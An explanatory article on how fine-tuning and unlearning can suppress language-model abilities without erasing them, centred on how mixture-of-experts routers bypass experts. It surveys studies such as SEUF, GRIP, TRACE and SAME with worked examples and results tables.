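# Abilities that language models keep but stop using: expert routing and activation pathways

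## How a model can keep an ability it does not use

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns most of its abilities in pretraining, when it is trained at length to make these predictions on a broad collection of text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests, gets better at one task or loses knowledge they consider dangerous. Fine-tuning often makes a model stop doing something it did before, but the underlying ability can survive in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

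Behaviour, in what follows, means what a model in fact outputs on a given kind of input. Capability means what its weights would let it do if the right internal computation ran. Anyone can observe behaviour by running the model. Capability takes inference, because nobody can try every input that might set the right computation going. A small observational study, *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), found a gap of this kind in three finished models: one type of content never appeared in 300 ordinary generations, although the models could reconstruct it on targeted request. (The study did not isolate what had opened the gap.)

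Papers differ in how they define "capability". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as a behaviour that a model shows consistently across similar questions and prompts. Under that definition, an unused ability is "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if only training can. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs.

### Erased, bypassed or damaged

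When a behaviour disappears, training may have erased the ability, so that the weights no longer support the computation on any input. Training may also have left the ability intact but bypassed, so that the computation would still work but the inputs that used to trigger it no longer do. Or it may have damaged the ability, so that only some of the machinery still works. Testing outputs alone cannot distinguish these cases, because each can produce the same wrong answer or refusal.

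A single training run can move a model from one of these conditions to another. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar. Each symbol in the grammar can expand into any of several pairs of lower-level symbols, which expand in the same way down to the tokens that the model sees. In the main experiment, every symbol had six of these expansion rules. The researchers then deleted three rules per symbol and fine-tuned the model on text that used only the other three. The fine-tuning included no penalty for the deleted rules, and the text contained nothing new to learn.

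The share of deleted rules in the model's own output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. Luo and colleagues then replaced a kept rule in each sequence with a deleted rule that had the same meaning, and compared the model's activations on the two versions. The activations were almost identical. When deleted rules appeared in the preceding text, the model could still use them to predict the next token almost as well as is theoretically possible.

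The activations drifted apart only after orders of magnitude more training steps, and the predictions got worse at about the same time. The time to suppress the behaviour grows with the inverse of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The time to erode the representations grows with the inverse square, as expected if random noise in the updates slowly accumulates. A learning rate ten times smaller would thus delay suppression tenfold and erosion a hundredfold. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar separation.

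The deleted rules were absent from the model's outputs at both checkpoints, but the underlying ability was intact at the earlier one and damaged at the later one. It is less clear how far these timescales apply to other kinds of training, because narrowing the data is gentler than training directly against particular answers.

Partial damage is hard to measure even with access to the model's probabilities. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another and tracked the log-probability it assigned to a sentence stating each fact, on a scale from 0, the value in the original model, to 1, the value just after the model learned the fact. For some facts, the model later answered none of the test questions correctly. When the training had consisted of repeated statements, these facts still kept about 69% of the original gain. Most of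 the incorrect answers gave the newest fact instead, so competition from newer facts could explain much of the failure without any further loss, and the missing 31% is not necessarily the share that was erased.

Researchers also disagree about when an ability counts as erased. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger brings it back with no change to the weights, and as erased otherwise. Under this definition, light retraining may still recover some "erased" knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use retraining as the test, and call forgetting reversible if a brief round of it almost restores the original performance. They report models whose overall performance had collapsed, and in which brief retraining restored abilities that prompt attacks and worked examples could not. These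 abilities were erased under the first definition but only suppressed under the second.

Neither criterion shows whether the old computation is intact. Retraining can reconnect a bypassed computation or repair a damaged one. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the computation works.

### Neurons that a shifted input switches off

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of overwriting it, later layers can use the results of earlier ones, unless a layer in between cancels them.

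A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. In a dense model every token passes through all the weights of every layer. The feed-forward part multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Leaving aside some normalisation, one can write it as a sum over neurons:

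FFN(x) = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream. Neuron i consists of a pattern kᵢ that it responds to, a threshold term bᵢ, and a vector vᵢ that it writes when active. The dot product kᵢ · x measures how far the input points along the pattern. In the simplest case, φ is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, and a neuron has pattern (1, 1), threshold term −2 and output vector (0, 3). The input (2, 1) gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the neuron is active at strength 1 and adds (0, 3) to the stream. If fine-tuning then changes an earlier layer so that the same prompt reaches the neuron as (0.5, 1), the sum is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5. The ReLU turns this into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. Its pattern, threshold term and output vector are unchanged, so it is still active at strength 2 if another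 prompt arrives as (1, 3).

An ability spread over many ReLU neurons can also switch off when each neuron's input shifts slightly below its threshold. This is one proposed explanation of why GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, writes less toxic text after preference training even though it keeps the neurons that promote toxic words. Many current models use smoother functions than ReLU, so a shifted input reduces a neuron's output without switching it off completely.

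### Experts that the router passes over

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts. A small learned function, the router, selects a few experts for each token. The model can therefore store far more in its weights than it uses to process any one token.

Most large models with downloadable weights now use this design. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue with entries up to late November 2026, lists mostly MoE models for that year and no dense model above 33 billion parameters. One of the largest entries, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, runs 16 of 896 routed experts per token in its MoE layers, plus two shared experts that process every token. The sparse models compared in Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* use between 2.9% and 20.8% of their parameters for each token.

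The computation in an MoE layer has three steps. In the notation of Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, slightly simplified, the router multiplies the input x by a matrix Θ to get one score per expert:

s = Θx

It then selects the set S of the k experts with the highest scores. The layer runs only those experts and adds up their outputs fⱼ(x), each with a weight that depends on its score:

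y = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x), where wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ), and both sums run over S only

The selected experts' output goes back into the residual stream. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as having 24 layers with 32 experts each, four of which run for each token.

For example, a layer might have four experts and run the two with the highest router scores. If the scores are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, the layer runs experts 1 and 2, with weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. Further training then raises the third expert's score from 1.4 to 1.6 and changes nothing else.

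| Expert | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Expert 2 is no longer selected, so its share of the output has fallen from 38% to zero, even though its score and weights are unchanged. The model can no longer do anything on this input that required expert 2. A shifted input in a dense layer silences neurons one at a time, but here a change of 0.2 in another expert's score removes a whole feed-forward network at once, however strongly its neurons would have responded.

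The third score could have risen because training changed the router's weights, or because earlier layers now pass a different x to an unchanged router. When the router's selection of experts changes during unlearning (further training meant to remove chosen knowledge), Zhu and colleagues call it expert selection shift.

Models differ in how they turn scores into weights. In *RouterInterp* (2026), the router computes weights for all experts before selecting any. The original scores then give expert 1 a weight of 0.43 and expert 2 a weight of 0.26, while the runner-up narrowly misses selection at 0.24. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also covers routers that pass each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and routers that rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to 1. None of these methods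 changes the order of the scores, so in each case the router selects experts 1 and 2 before the change and experts 1 and 3 after it.

### Why an unselected expert can survive further training

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. After the shift in the example, the layer's output for this token has no term involving expert 2. Changing expert 2's weights would not change that output, so their gradient through it is zero. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that a token provides no direct gradient to an expert the router did not select for it.

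Further training can protect an ability by accident. Suppose that fine-tuning penalises answers on some topic, and the router starts sending questions on that topic to other experts. Those tokens then no longer directly update the experts that held the relevant knowledge. The penalty has also gone away, so there is no longer any pressure to change those experts.

The protection is incomplete, though. Other tokens may still select expert 2 and can change its weights for reasons unrelated to the topic. Even the original token can have an indirect effect, because attention reads from earlier tokens, some of which may have passed through expert 2 in the same layer. Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, whether or not they took part in the computation. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, which studied a different kind of ability, weight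 decay caused models to lose unused representations sooner. An expert whose weights never change can also stop being useful if earlier layers change so much that its inputs no longer match the patterns it learned.

Whether the router starts using a dropped expert again depends partly on how it computes the experts' weights. In the standard set-up that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes, the weights come only from the scores of the selected experts. An unselected expert's score then does not affect the output, so the token gives the router no direct training signal about that expert. If the weights come from all the scores, the unselected ones still appear in the denominator, and some signal gets through. Developers often add a separate training term that rewards even use of the experts because, as *RouterInterp* notes, models otherwise tend to rely on a few experts and leave the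 others undertrained. This term can bring neglected experts back into use, but not necessarily for the tokens they used to process.

### Tests for a bypassed ability

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the correct answer to a question, from a model's activations. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the activations contain that information. This does not show that the model can use the information, and a flexible enough probe may compute the answer from other information in the activations.

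Ablation addresses use more directly. The researcher removes a component, or sets it or a direction in activation space to zero, and watches what changes. If a lost behaviour comes back, the component was helping to suppress an ability that the rest of the model still had. If a behaviour disappears instead, it depended on the component, at least on the inputs in the test. (Deleting part of a network can also break things in uninteresting ways, so a behaviour that returns tells more than one that vanishes.)

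In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. In the dense example above, replacing the shifted input (0.5, 1) with the old input (2, 1) makes the neuron write (0, 3) again. When patching restores a behaviour, the patched activation carried what was missing, and the later layers can still use it. If the patch is close to the output, however, the activation may already contain the finished answer, in which case most of the computation happened in the run it came from.

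Changing the prompt can show that a model has kept an ability, and it requires no access to the model's internals. If a different wording, instruction or context brings the behaviour back, some route from input to behaviour still works with the current weights. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies this to OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave more unrequested advice in supportive conversations than the earlier GPT-4.1. Adding an instruction to reflect and validate, and to advise only when asked, raised GPT-5's average score for restraint from 5.91 to 9.32, so the model had not completely lost the ability. The result does not show that training suppressed the ability, and the paper does not claim that it did. The same instruction raised the older GPT-4o's score even more, from 4.13 to 8.33, so it may help any model. A failed prompt is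 weak evidence that an ability is gone, because another prompt might succeed. If a prompt contains the missing knowledge, its success does not show that the model kept that knowledge.

Quick retraining changes the weights a little and measures how fast the ability returns. A fast return suggests that much of what the ability needs was still in place, but the strength of this evidence depends on the retraining data. Xu and colleagues limit the retraining set to the size of the forget set, the material that the model was supposed to lose, and draw it from the forget set itself, from related material or from unrelated text. Recovery is quickest with the forget set, but the model could be learning that material afresh. Recovery from unrelated text is better evidence that the ability was preserved, because the lost answers are not in that text. A researcher who retrains on the forget set needs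 a comparison model that never had the ability. If that model learns just as fast from the same examples, the quick recovery is no evidence that anything survived.

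## Unlearning in mixture-of-experts models

Developers turn to unlearning when a model has picked up something in pretraining that it should not have, such as private data, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for building weapons. Retraining the model without that material would be the clean solution, but it costs too much for a large model. Unlearning methods instead use two collections of text: the forget set and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. A common training loss combines the two:

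L = −L_forget + λ L_retain

L_forget is the model's prediction error on the forget set, L_retain is its error on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of L_retain. Minimising L raises L_forget while keeping L_retain low. The formula does not refer to where the model stores its knowledge, so any change that makes the model predict the forget set badly will lower the loss. In an MoE model, one such change is to send the forget-set text to experts that store little knowledge about it.

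### Why the router is the cheaper thing to change

In the earlier example, a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, and it runs the top two. If expert 2 supplies the knowledge that the developers want to remove, training can bypass that knowledge by lowering the expert's score by slightly more than 0.1, so that expert 3 runs instead. Erasing the knowledge is harder because training has to alter a whole feed-forward network so that it fails on one topic and still does its other work.

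Ordinary gradient steps can cause this swap even though the gradient does not account for it. While expert 2 runs, its output makes the forget-set text more probable, so the loss falls slightly when expert 2 contributes less to the layer's output. Each step therefore lowers expert 2's score slightly relative to expert 1's. Once expert 2's score falls below 1.4, expert 3 replaces it, and the token no longer updates expert 2 directly.

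The routers also make up a tiny share of the model's weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, has 48 MoE layers, each with 128 experts, eight of which run for each token. Each expert's score comes from 2,048 router weights, so all the routers together hold about 12.6 million weights, or 0.04% of the model. A forget set on one narrow topic contains similar text, so its tokens probably have similar directions in the residual stream. A small change to one expert's router weights can then raise or lower that expert's score for many of those tokens at once.

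Freezing the router's weights during unlearning does not freeze its choices, because its inputs can still change. Suppose a token reaches a layer as (1, 1), expert A has router weights (1, 0), and expert B has (0, 0.9). A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so the router selects A. Unlearning then changes an expert in an earlier layer, and the same token arrives as (0.9, 1.1). Now A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.99, so the unchanged router selects B. This swap changes the layer's output and therefore the input to the next router, so small shifts in early layers can lead to many changed choices deeper in the model.

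### Forget-set text moves to other experts

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe this problem, in *SEUF*. They tested unlearning on two MoE models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They tried to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional subjects. Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

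They used four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set. Gradient difference adds the retain term, as in the formula above. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes forget-set text less probable than it was under the original model, and its effect weakens as the probability falls. Representation misdirection (RMU) moves the model's activations for forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values.

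The dense models mostly lost the hazardous knowledge with a modest drop in general ability, but the drop was much larger in the MoE models. RMU lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 0.42 to 0.26, but it also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 0.60 to 0.36.

To find out why, Zhuang and colleagues recorded which experts the routers selected. In the original DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens from the forget set. During gradient ascent, the overlap between the experts selected for that text and the original model's selection fell steadily as the loss improved. It also fell when they kept the routers' weights fixed, as expected from the example with experts A and B.

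They conclude that the model stops using the experts that held the knowledge, and that the forgetting gradient then alters replacements that never held it. Damage to these replacements would explain the loss of general ability. They also applied gradient ascent to only some of the weights, which helps test whether the model does stop using the original experts.

| Model | Weights trained | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
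|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None (original) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routers and experts | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Routers only | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Experts only | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None (original) | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Routers and experts | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Routers only | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Experts only | 0.26 | 0.34 |

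In the routers-only runs, changing the routers is enough to bring WMDP accuracy down to chance. Every expert keeps its original weights, so nothing stored in the experts has been lost. But MMLU accuracy also falls most of the way to chance, so these runs disrupt the model's routing in general rather than diverting a single topic. The experts-only runs also reach chance on WMDP, but those results are harder to interpret because the experts' weights have changed and the frozen routers may also be sending tokens to different experts.

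Zhuang and colleagues propose a remedy, also called SEUF, that picks the expert that the router weights most heavily on the forget set. It trains only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the model, and adds a loss term so that the router keeps selecting that expert. With RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF raised MMLU accuracy after unlearning from 0.36 to 0.54, while WMDP accuracy stayed at chance.

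They also ran the same method on a randomly chosen expert. On Qwen1.5-MoE this left WMDP accuracy at 0.35, so the heavily used expert had some special connection with the topic. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite the random expert worked about as well, with WMDP accuracy at 0.27 against 0.29 for the chosen one. On RWKU, a second unlearning benchmark, the chosen expert did better in both models. Heavy use of an expert is therefore a reasonable but unreliable clue to where a model stores its knowledge of a topic.

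### Holding the choices still

Zhu and colleagues measure expert selection shift with a metric they call routing stability. For each input and layer, they count the experts that the router selects both before and after unlearning, then divide by the number of distinct experts in the two selections combined. Routing stability is the average of this ratio, which is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. In the four-expert layer, a change from experts 1 and 2 to experts 1 and 3 leaves one shared expert out of three, which gives 0.33. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model they used for their main experiments, keeping five of the eight selected experts and replacing three gives 5/11, or 0.45. Two random selections of eight experts from 128 would give about 0.03.

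In the WMDP-Cyber experiments, which cover the benchmark's cybersecurity questions, gradient difference reduced routing stability to 0.21. Keeping fewer than three of the original eight experts would produce that score. Routing stability was between 0.42 and 0.45 for NPO, RMU and a fourth method, which penalises departures from the original model's predictions on retain-set text.

These values come from the retain set, the text that unlearning was supposed to leave alone. They measure how much the training disturbed the model's processing of that text, and don't show that it diverted questions about the forgotten topic. If it had diverted only those questions, stability on the retain set would have stayed near 1. The direct evidence of diversion is still the falling overlap that Zhuang and colleagues measured on the forget set.

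The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, GRIP, restricts how training may change the router. Write θⱼ for the router's weights for expert j, and Δθⱼ for a proposed change to them. For every retain-set input x that selects expert j, the change must satisfy

Δθⱼ · x = 0

so that the expert's score on that input does not move. On retain-set inputs that do not select expert j, its score may change as long as it stays too low for selection. In the four-expert layer, expert 3 could rise from 1.4 to 1.49 but not to 1.6. Training otherwise runs as usual, and a projection removes the part of each router update that would break these rules. The router keeps plenty of freedom, because the retain-set inputs that select a given expert typically span only about 50 of the 2,048 dimensions.

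A variant that takes less compute leaves the unlearning run unrestricted and repairs the router once at the end. It solves, layer by layer, for the router weights that bring the scores on the drifted retain-set inputs as close as possible to their original values. The table gives results on WMDP-Cyber for two of the four unlearning methods. Forget accuracy is accuracy on the hazardous questions, and retain accuracy is accuracy on knowledge the model should keep.

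| Unlearning method | Treatment of the router | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Unrestricted | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gradient difference | GRIP during training | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | Repaired afterwards | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| RMU | Unrestricted | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| RMU | Frozen weights | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
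| RMU | GRIP during training | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| RMU | Repaired afterwards | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Both versions of GRIP kept stability at 0.94 or higher across all four unlearning methods. Freezing the router gave a stability of 0.57, only somewhat better than with no restriction, and saved none of the general knowledge. Since the frozen router's weights never changed, the remaining instability must have come from changes in the inputs it received from earlier layers.

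The repaired models provide some of the best evidence for a bypassed ability, although it concerns knowledge that unlearning was not meant to remove. The repair changes only the router's weights, after unlearning has finished. With RMU, it raised retain accuracy from 0.35 to 0.66, while forget accuracy rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. A one-off adjustment of routing scores could hardly have taught the model that much general knowledge, so most of the regained knowledge must have survived unlearning in weights that the model was no longer using properly.

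That small rise does not show whether the hazardous knowledge survived, because the repair is fitted to retain-set text and may not send hazardous questions back to their old experts. GRIP's training-time version has the same limitation. Its rules cover only retain-set inputs, so the router may still change in ways that mostly affect the routing of forget-set inputs. Zhu and colleagues argue that the rules limit these changes indirectly, because the same router weights handle both kinds of text.

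When the restriction covered only the forget set, forget accuracy still fell to 0.26, but retain accuracy was only 0.41. Unlearning can therefore reach chance without using the router's weights to divert the forget-set questions. When the restriction covered both sets, forget accuracy fell only to 0.31. Some of the forgetting may have depended on being able to reroute the questions, but restricting both sets also leaves the model less room for changes of any kind.

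### Experts that get the forgetting without the protection

The experts that handle the forget set may suffer a good deal before the router drops them. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, work out how much of the training signal reaches each one. For gradient difference, the gradient on expert j is

−pᶠ gᶠ + λ pʳ gʳ

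Here pᶠ and pʳ are the fractions of forget-set and retain-set tokens that the router sends to the expert, and gᶠ and gʳ are the average gradients from those tokens. The retain set therefore protects an expert only in proportion to how often the router sends retain-set tokens to it.

Xie and colleagues measured both fractions in Qwen and DeepSeek models, with WMDP text as the forget set and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Some experts that the forget set used heavily rarely received retain-set tokens. Suppose 40% of forget-set tokens select an expert and only 2% of retain-set tokens do. If λ is 1 and the average gradients are equally large, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection. Setting λ to 20 would balance the two for this expert, but it would also multiply the protection by 20 for experts that already had enough.

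This offers a second explanation for the loss of general ability: the original experts lose other abilities because the retain set seldom exercises them. Zhuang and colleagues instead attribute the loss to damage to the replacement experts. Both explanations could apply to the same model at different points in training.

The formula also implies that routing protects an expert's knowledge only once pᶠ has fallen. While the router still selects an expert for most forget-set tokens, that expert receives more of the forgetting gradient than almost any other. An expert that the router drops early may keep most of its knowledge, while one that stays selected for longer may lose it. A single unlearning run could therefore erase some facts and leave others in experts that the router now rarely selects for them.

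Xie and colleagues propose TRACE, which trains only the experts that the forget set uses unusually often and gives more weight to retain-set tokens that pass through those experts. In their tests, the original Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.60 on MMLU. Plain gradient difference reduced this to 0.23, training only the selected experts gave 0.57, and adding the extra weighting gave 0.58. WMDP-Cyber accuracy was between 0.27 and 0.28 in all three runs. DeepSeek-V2-Lite originally scored 0.57 on MMLU, and the same three approaches gave 0.37, 0.53 and 0.55 respectively.

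Most of the benefit came from leaving the other experts alone. Protecting the selected experts better, which the gradient analysis supports, added one or two points. This pattern fits the earlier account of drift, since later routers should receive more familiar inputs when fewer experts have been altered. But we cannot tell from the scores on the hazardous questions whether TRACE erased the knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

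### How much returns with the original experts

Zhu and colleagues tested for surviving knowledge more directly. They ran the unlearned model on hazardous questions using the experts that the original model had selected for them. They included only questions for which unlearning had changed the selection, because restoring the original experts would have made no difference to the others. If the old experts still hold the knowledge and the rest of the model can still use it, accuracy should go up.

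| Unlearned model | Accuracy with its own expert choices | Accuracy with the original choices |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction on the router | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| SEUF | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| GRIP during training | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The unrestricted model gained 11 percentage points. If a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, an accuracy of 0.26 means that it knows about 1% of the answers, and 0.37 means about 16%. (One version of the paper puts the recovery at 61%, a figure that does not match these accuracies.)

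Whether 16% is a lot depends on how much the model knew before unlearning, which Zhu and colleagues do not report for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Xie and colleagues provide a rough comparison from two smaller MoE models, with original WMDP-Cyber accuracies of 0.42 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.39 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If Qwen3-30B-A3B also started at 0.42, it lost 16 points in unlearning and regained 11 of them, or 69%, with the original expert choices. If it started at 0.39, it regained 85% of the loss. But it is a newer and larger model and may well have started higher, in which case the recovered share would be smaller: 46% from a start of 0.50 and 32% from 0.60. Across these assumed starting accuracies, the recovery ranges from about a third of the lost accuracy to most of it.

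The baseline is also slightly uncertain. The 0.26 figure equals the unrestricted RMU model's accuracy in the main experiment, whereas the 0.37 comes only from questions whose experts changed. If the two figures come from different sets of questions, some of the gain could be due to a difference in difficulty. However, the model selects eight experts per token in each of 48 layers, so most questions probably had at least one changed choice, and the two sets may be nearly the same.

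Better general functioning could also explain part of the gain. Unrestricted unlearning left the model bad at almost everything, and the original experts may have helped it read the questions properly and rule out implausible options. The GRIP model offers a rough check. It kept much of its general ability, with a retain accuracy of 0.65, but reached only 0.27 with the original experts, so general ability alone apparently does not get a model to 0.37 on these questions. However, GRIP's unlearning might also have removed the model's skill at ruling out options in this field. The most likely explanation is still that some relevant knowledge survived in the unrestricted model.

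It is less clear whether the router hid the knowledge. Zhu and colleagues also reworded the prompts without imposing any expert choices, and accuracy on the forgotten questions rose to between 0.37 and 0.38. The new wording might have sent the questions back to their old experts. If it did not, the model could reach about as much of the knowledge through other experts as through the original ones, so the original ones were not essential. The knowledge could then be spread over many experts, or lie partly in the attention layers, which every token passes through.

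A comparison of versions of the method supports the idea that the knowledge is spread across experts. With GRIP's restriction in force, restoring the original expert choices recovered 7 points when a single expert had been trained, and 3 when all the active experts had been. Both models scored near chance when they used their own choices, so ordinary testing would have missed the difference. If one expert had held all the knowledge, training the others should have had little effect.

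Another problem is that much of what counts as forgotten in these experiments was probably never in the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) compares WMDP's correct answers with the text that researchers use as the forget set. At least one longer keyword from the correct answer appears in that text for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, against 92.9% of the biology questions, and many of the matches are coincidences. When a model loses an answer that was not in the forget set, the training has suppressed or disturbed a whole field of knowledge, and some of the answers may well come back under other conditions.

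The evidence supports a mixture of bypass and damage. Some hazardous knowledge survived unrestricted unlearning, and expert selection shift probably helped hide it. But restoring the original expert choices did not clearly bring back the model's earlier performance, and whatever did not return may be erased, damaged or inaccessible for some other reason.

The same caution applies to GRIP's 3-point recovery. It shows that little returns by this one route, but quick retraining might bring back more. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) makes the same objection to methods like SEUF. These methods use the experts to decide where to unlearn, but they only overwrite values inside experts that stay in the model, and a growing body of research finds that later training can undo such changes. The paper instead proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into designated experts that a developer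 can then remove.

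## Experts with relevant knowledge that the router does not select

Unlearning pushes a model to route certain text away from the experts that contain relevant knowledge. Routing can also change when developers only want to teach the model something new. Even a router unchanged since the model's release may fail to select an expert that would have helped.

### Training on one task after another

Neural networks that learn several tasks in sequence tend to get worse at the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In an MoE model, later training may damage an earlier ability by overwriting the experts that handled the task. It may also change the router so that the task's inputs go to other experts, in which case the original experts keep the ability but no longer receive the inputs that use it.

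Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, tried to separate these two effects. (This is a different group from the Xie and colleagues who proposed TRACE.) They started with LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a dense model that answers questions about images, and added small experts to its feed-forward layers. Each expert is a LoRA module, a pair of thin matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ that training adjusts while the original weights W₀ stay fixed:

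h = W₀x + Σᵢ ωᵢ BᵢAᵢx

The router sets the weights ωᵢ. The model learned eight tasks in turn, starting with ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers saved the router and the experts after each task.

To isolate the router's effect, they kept the experts and internal representations from the end of the first task and swapped in the routers from later stages. They then retested the model on ScienceQA.

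| Router saved after task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original routing | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Accuracy lost (points) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Only the router's weights differed between these runs, so they must have caused the loss, and restoring the original router would undo it. This is a very clear case of a bypassed ability, but the effect is very small. Overlap went from 0.933 with the earliest of these routers to 0.927 with the last, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.1 points. Overlap also predicts the loss only roughly. The routers from tasks 2 and 6 had almost the same overlap, but accuracy fell nearly twice as much with the task 6 router.

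In ordinary sequential training, where the experts change too, a plain version of the model lost 11.9 points on ScienceQA by the end. In the swap test, the final router accounts for only 1.3 points. We cannot simply subtract one from the other, because a router and its experts adapt to each other during training, so a late router may suit late experts better than early ones. Still, most of the forgetting seems to depend on changes in the experts.

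Xie and colleagues also ran the reverse test, freezing the experts from each later stage and retraining only the router on ScienceQA. This did not restore the original accuracy, and the shortfall was especially large after the second and fifth tasks. The result suggests that the experts themselves had lost some of their skills.

Some of that shortfall may come from capitalization rather than lost knowledge of science. The second task's answers are mostly lowercase, and after the model learned it, 70.6% of its semantically correct ScienceQA predictions counted as wrong only because it wrote "a" instead of "A". Accuracy rebounded after the third task, whose labels often begin with a capital letter. The fifth task's answers are also mostly lowercase, so the two worst results in the reverse test follow the two lowercase tasks. The experts had probably both lost some skill and learned a new way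 of writing answers. With the tasks in a different order, the plain model scored 0% on ScienceQA even though 72.5% of its predictions were semantically correct.

Changes in the router may do more harm indirectly. When the researchers restricted router updates to keep earlier inputs on their old routes, average accuracy over the eight tasks after training was 61.3%, against 50.6% without the restriction. The lower figure comes from an earlier paper, so the two runs may differ in other ways. The gap is much larger than the effect in the swap test. A plausible reason is that routing also determines which experts each new task overwrites, which the swap test leaves out because its experts are frozen.

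### Attention as a rival explanation

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, trace the problem to the attention step before the router. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect different information from earlier tokens. The layer combines their results into one vector before the router scores the experts. Chen and colleagues added experts to Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model, and trained linear probes on this vector. The probes could identify the text's domain and stance, as well as the token's frequency and position.

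The router selects an expert based on the token's whole mixture of features, so tokens with quite different combinations of features end up at the same expert. Chen and colleagues found that these combinations push the expert's weights in almost unrelated directions during training. An update for one combination therefore does little to protect the others, and training on a new task can make an expert worse at handling old inputs that the router still sends to it.

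They measure the mixing with an effective number of combinations:

N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

Here p(c) is the share of the expert's old-task tokens that have combination c. If an expert receives four combinations equally often, N is 4. If one combination makes up 97% of the tokens and the other three make up 1% each, N is about 1.06. Experts with a higher N had larger increases in error on old tasks after further training.

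On this account, the forgetting comes from how the router receives attention's output, not from changes to the attention weights. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the output vector into slices and gave each slice its own router and experts. On a sequence of eight text tasks, this reduced the average drop in performance on earlier tasks from 11.2 points to 4.5. A single-router model with about as many parameters and almost exactly as many possible expert choices dropped 9.3 points, so having more routes to choose from explains only a small part of the improvement.

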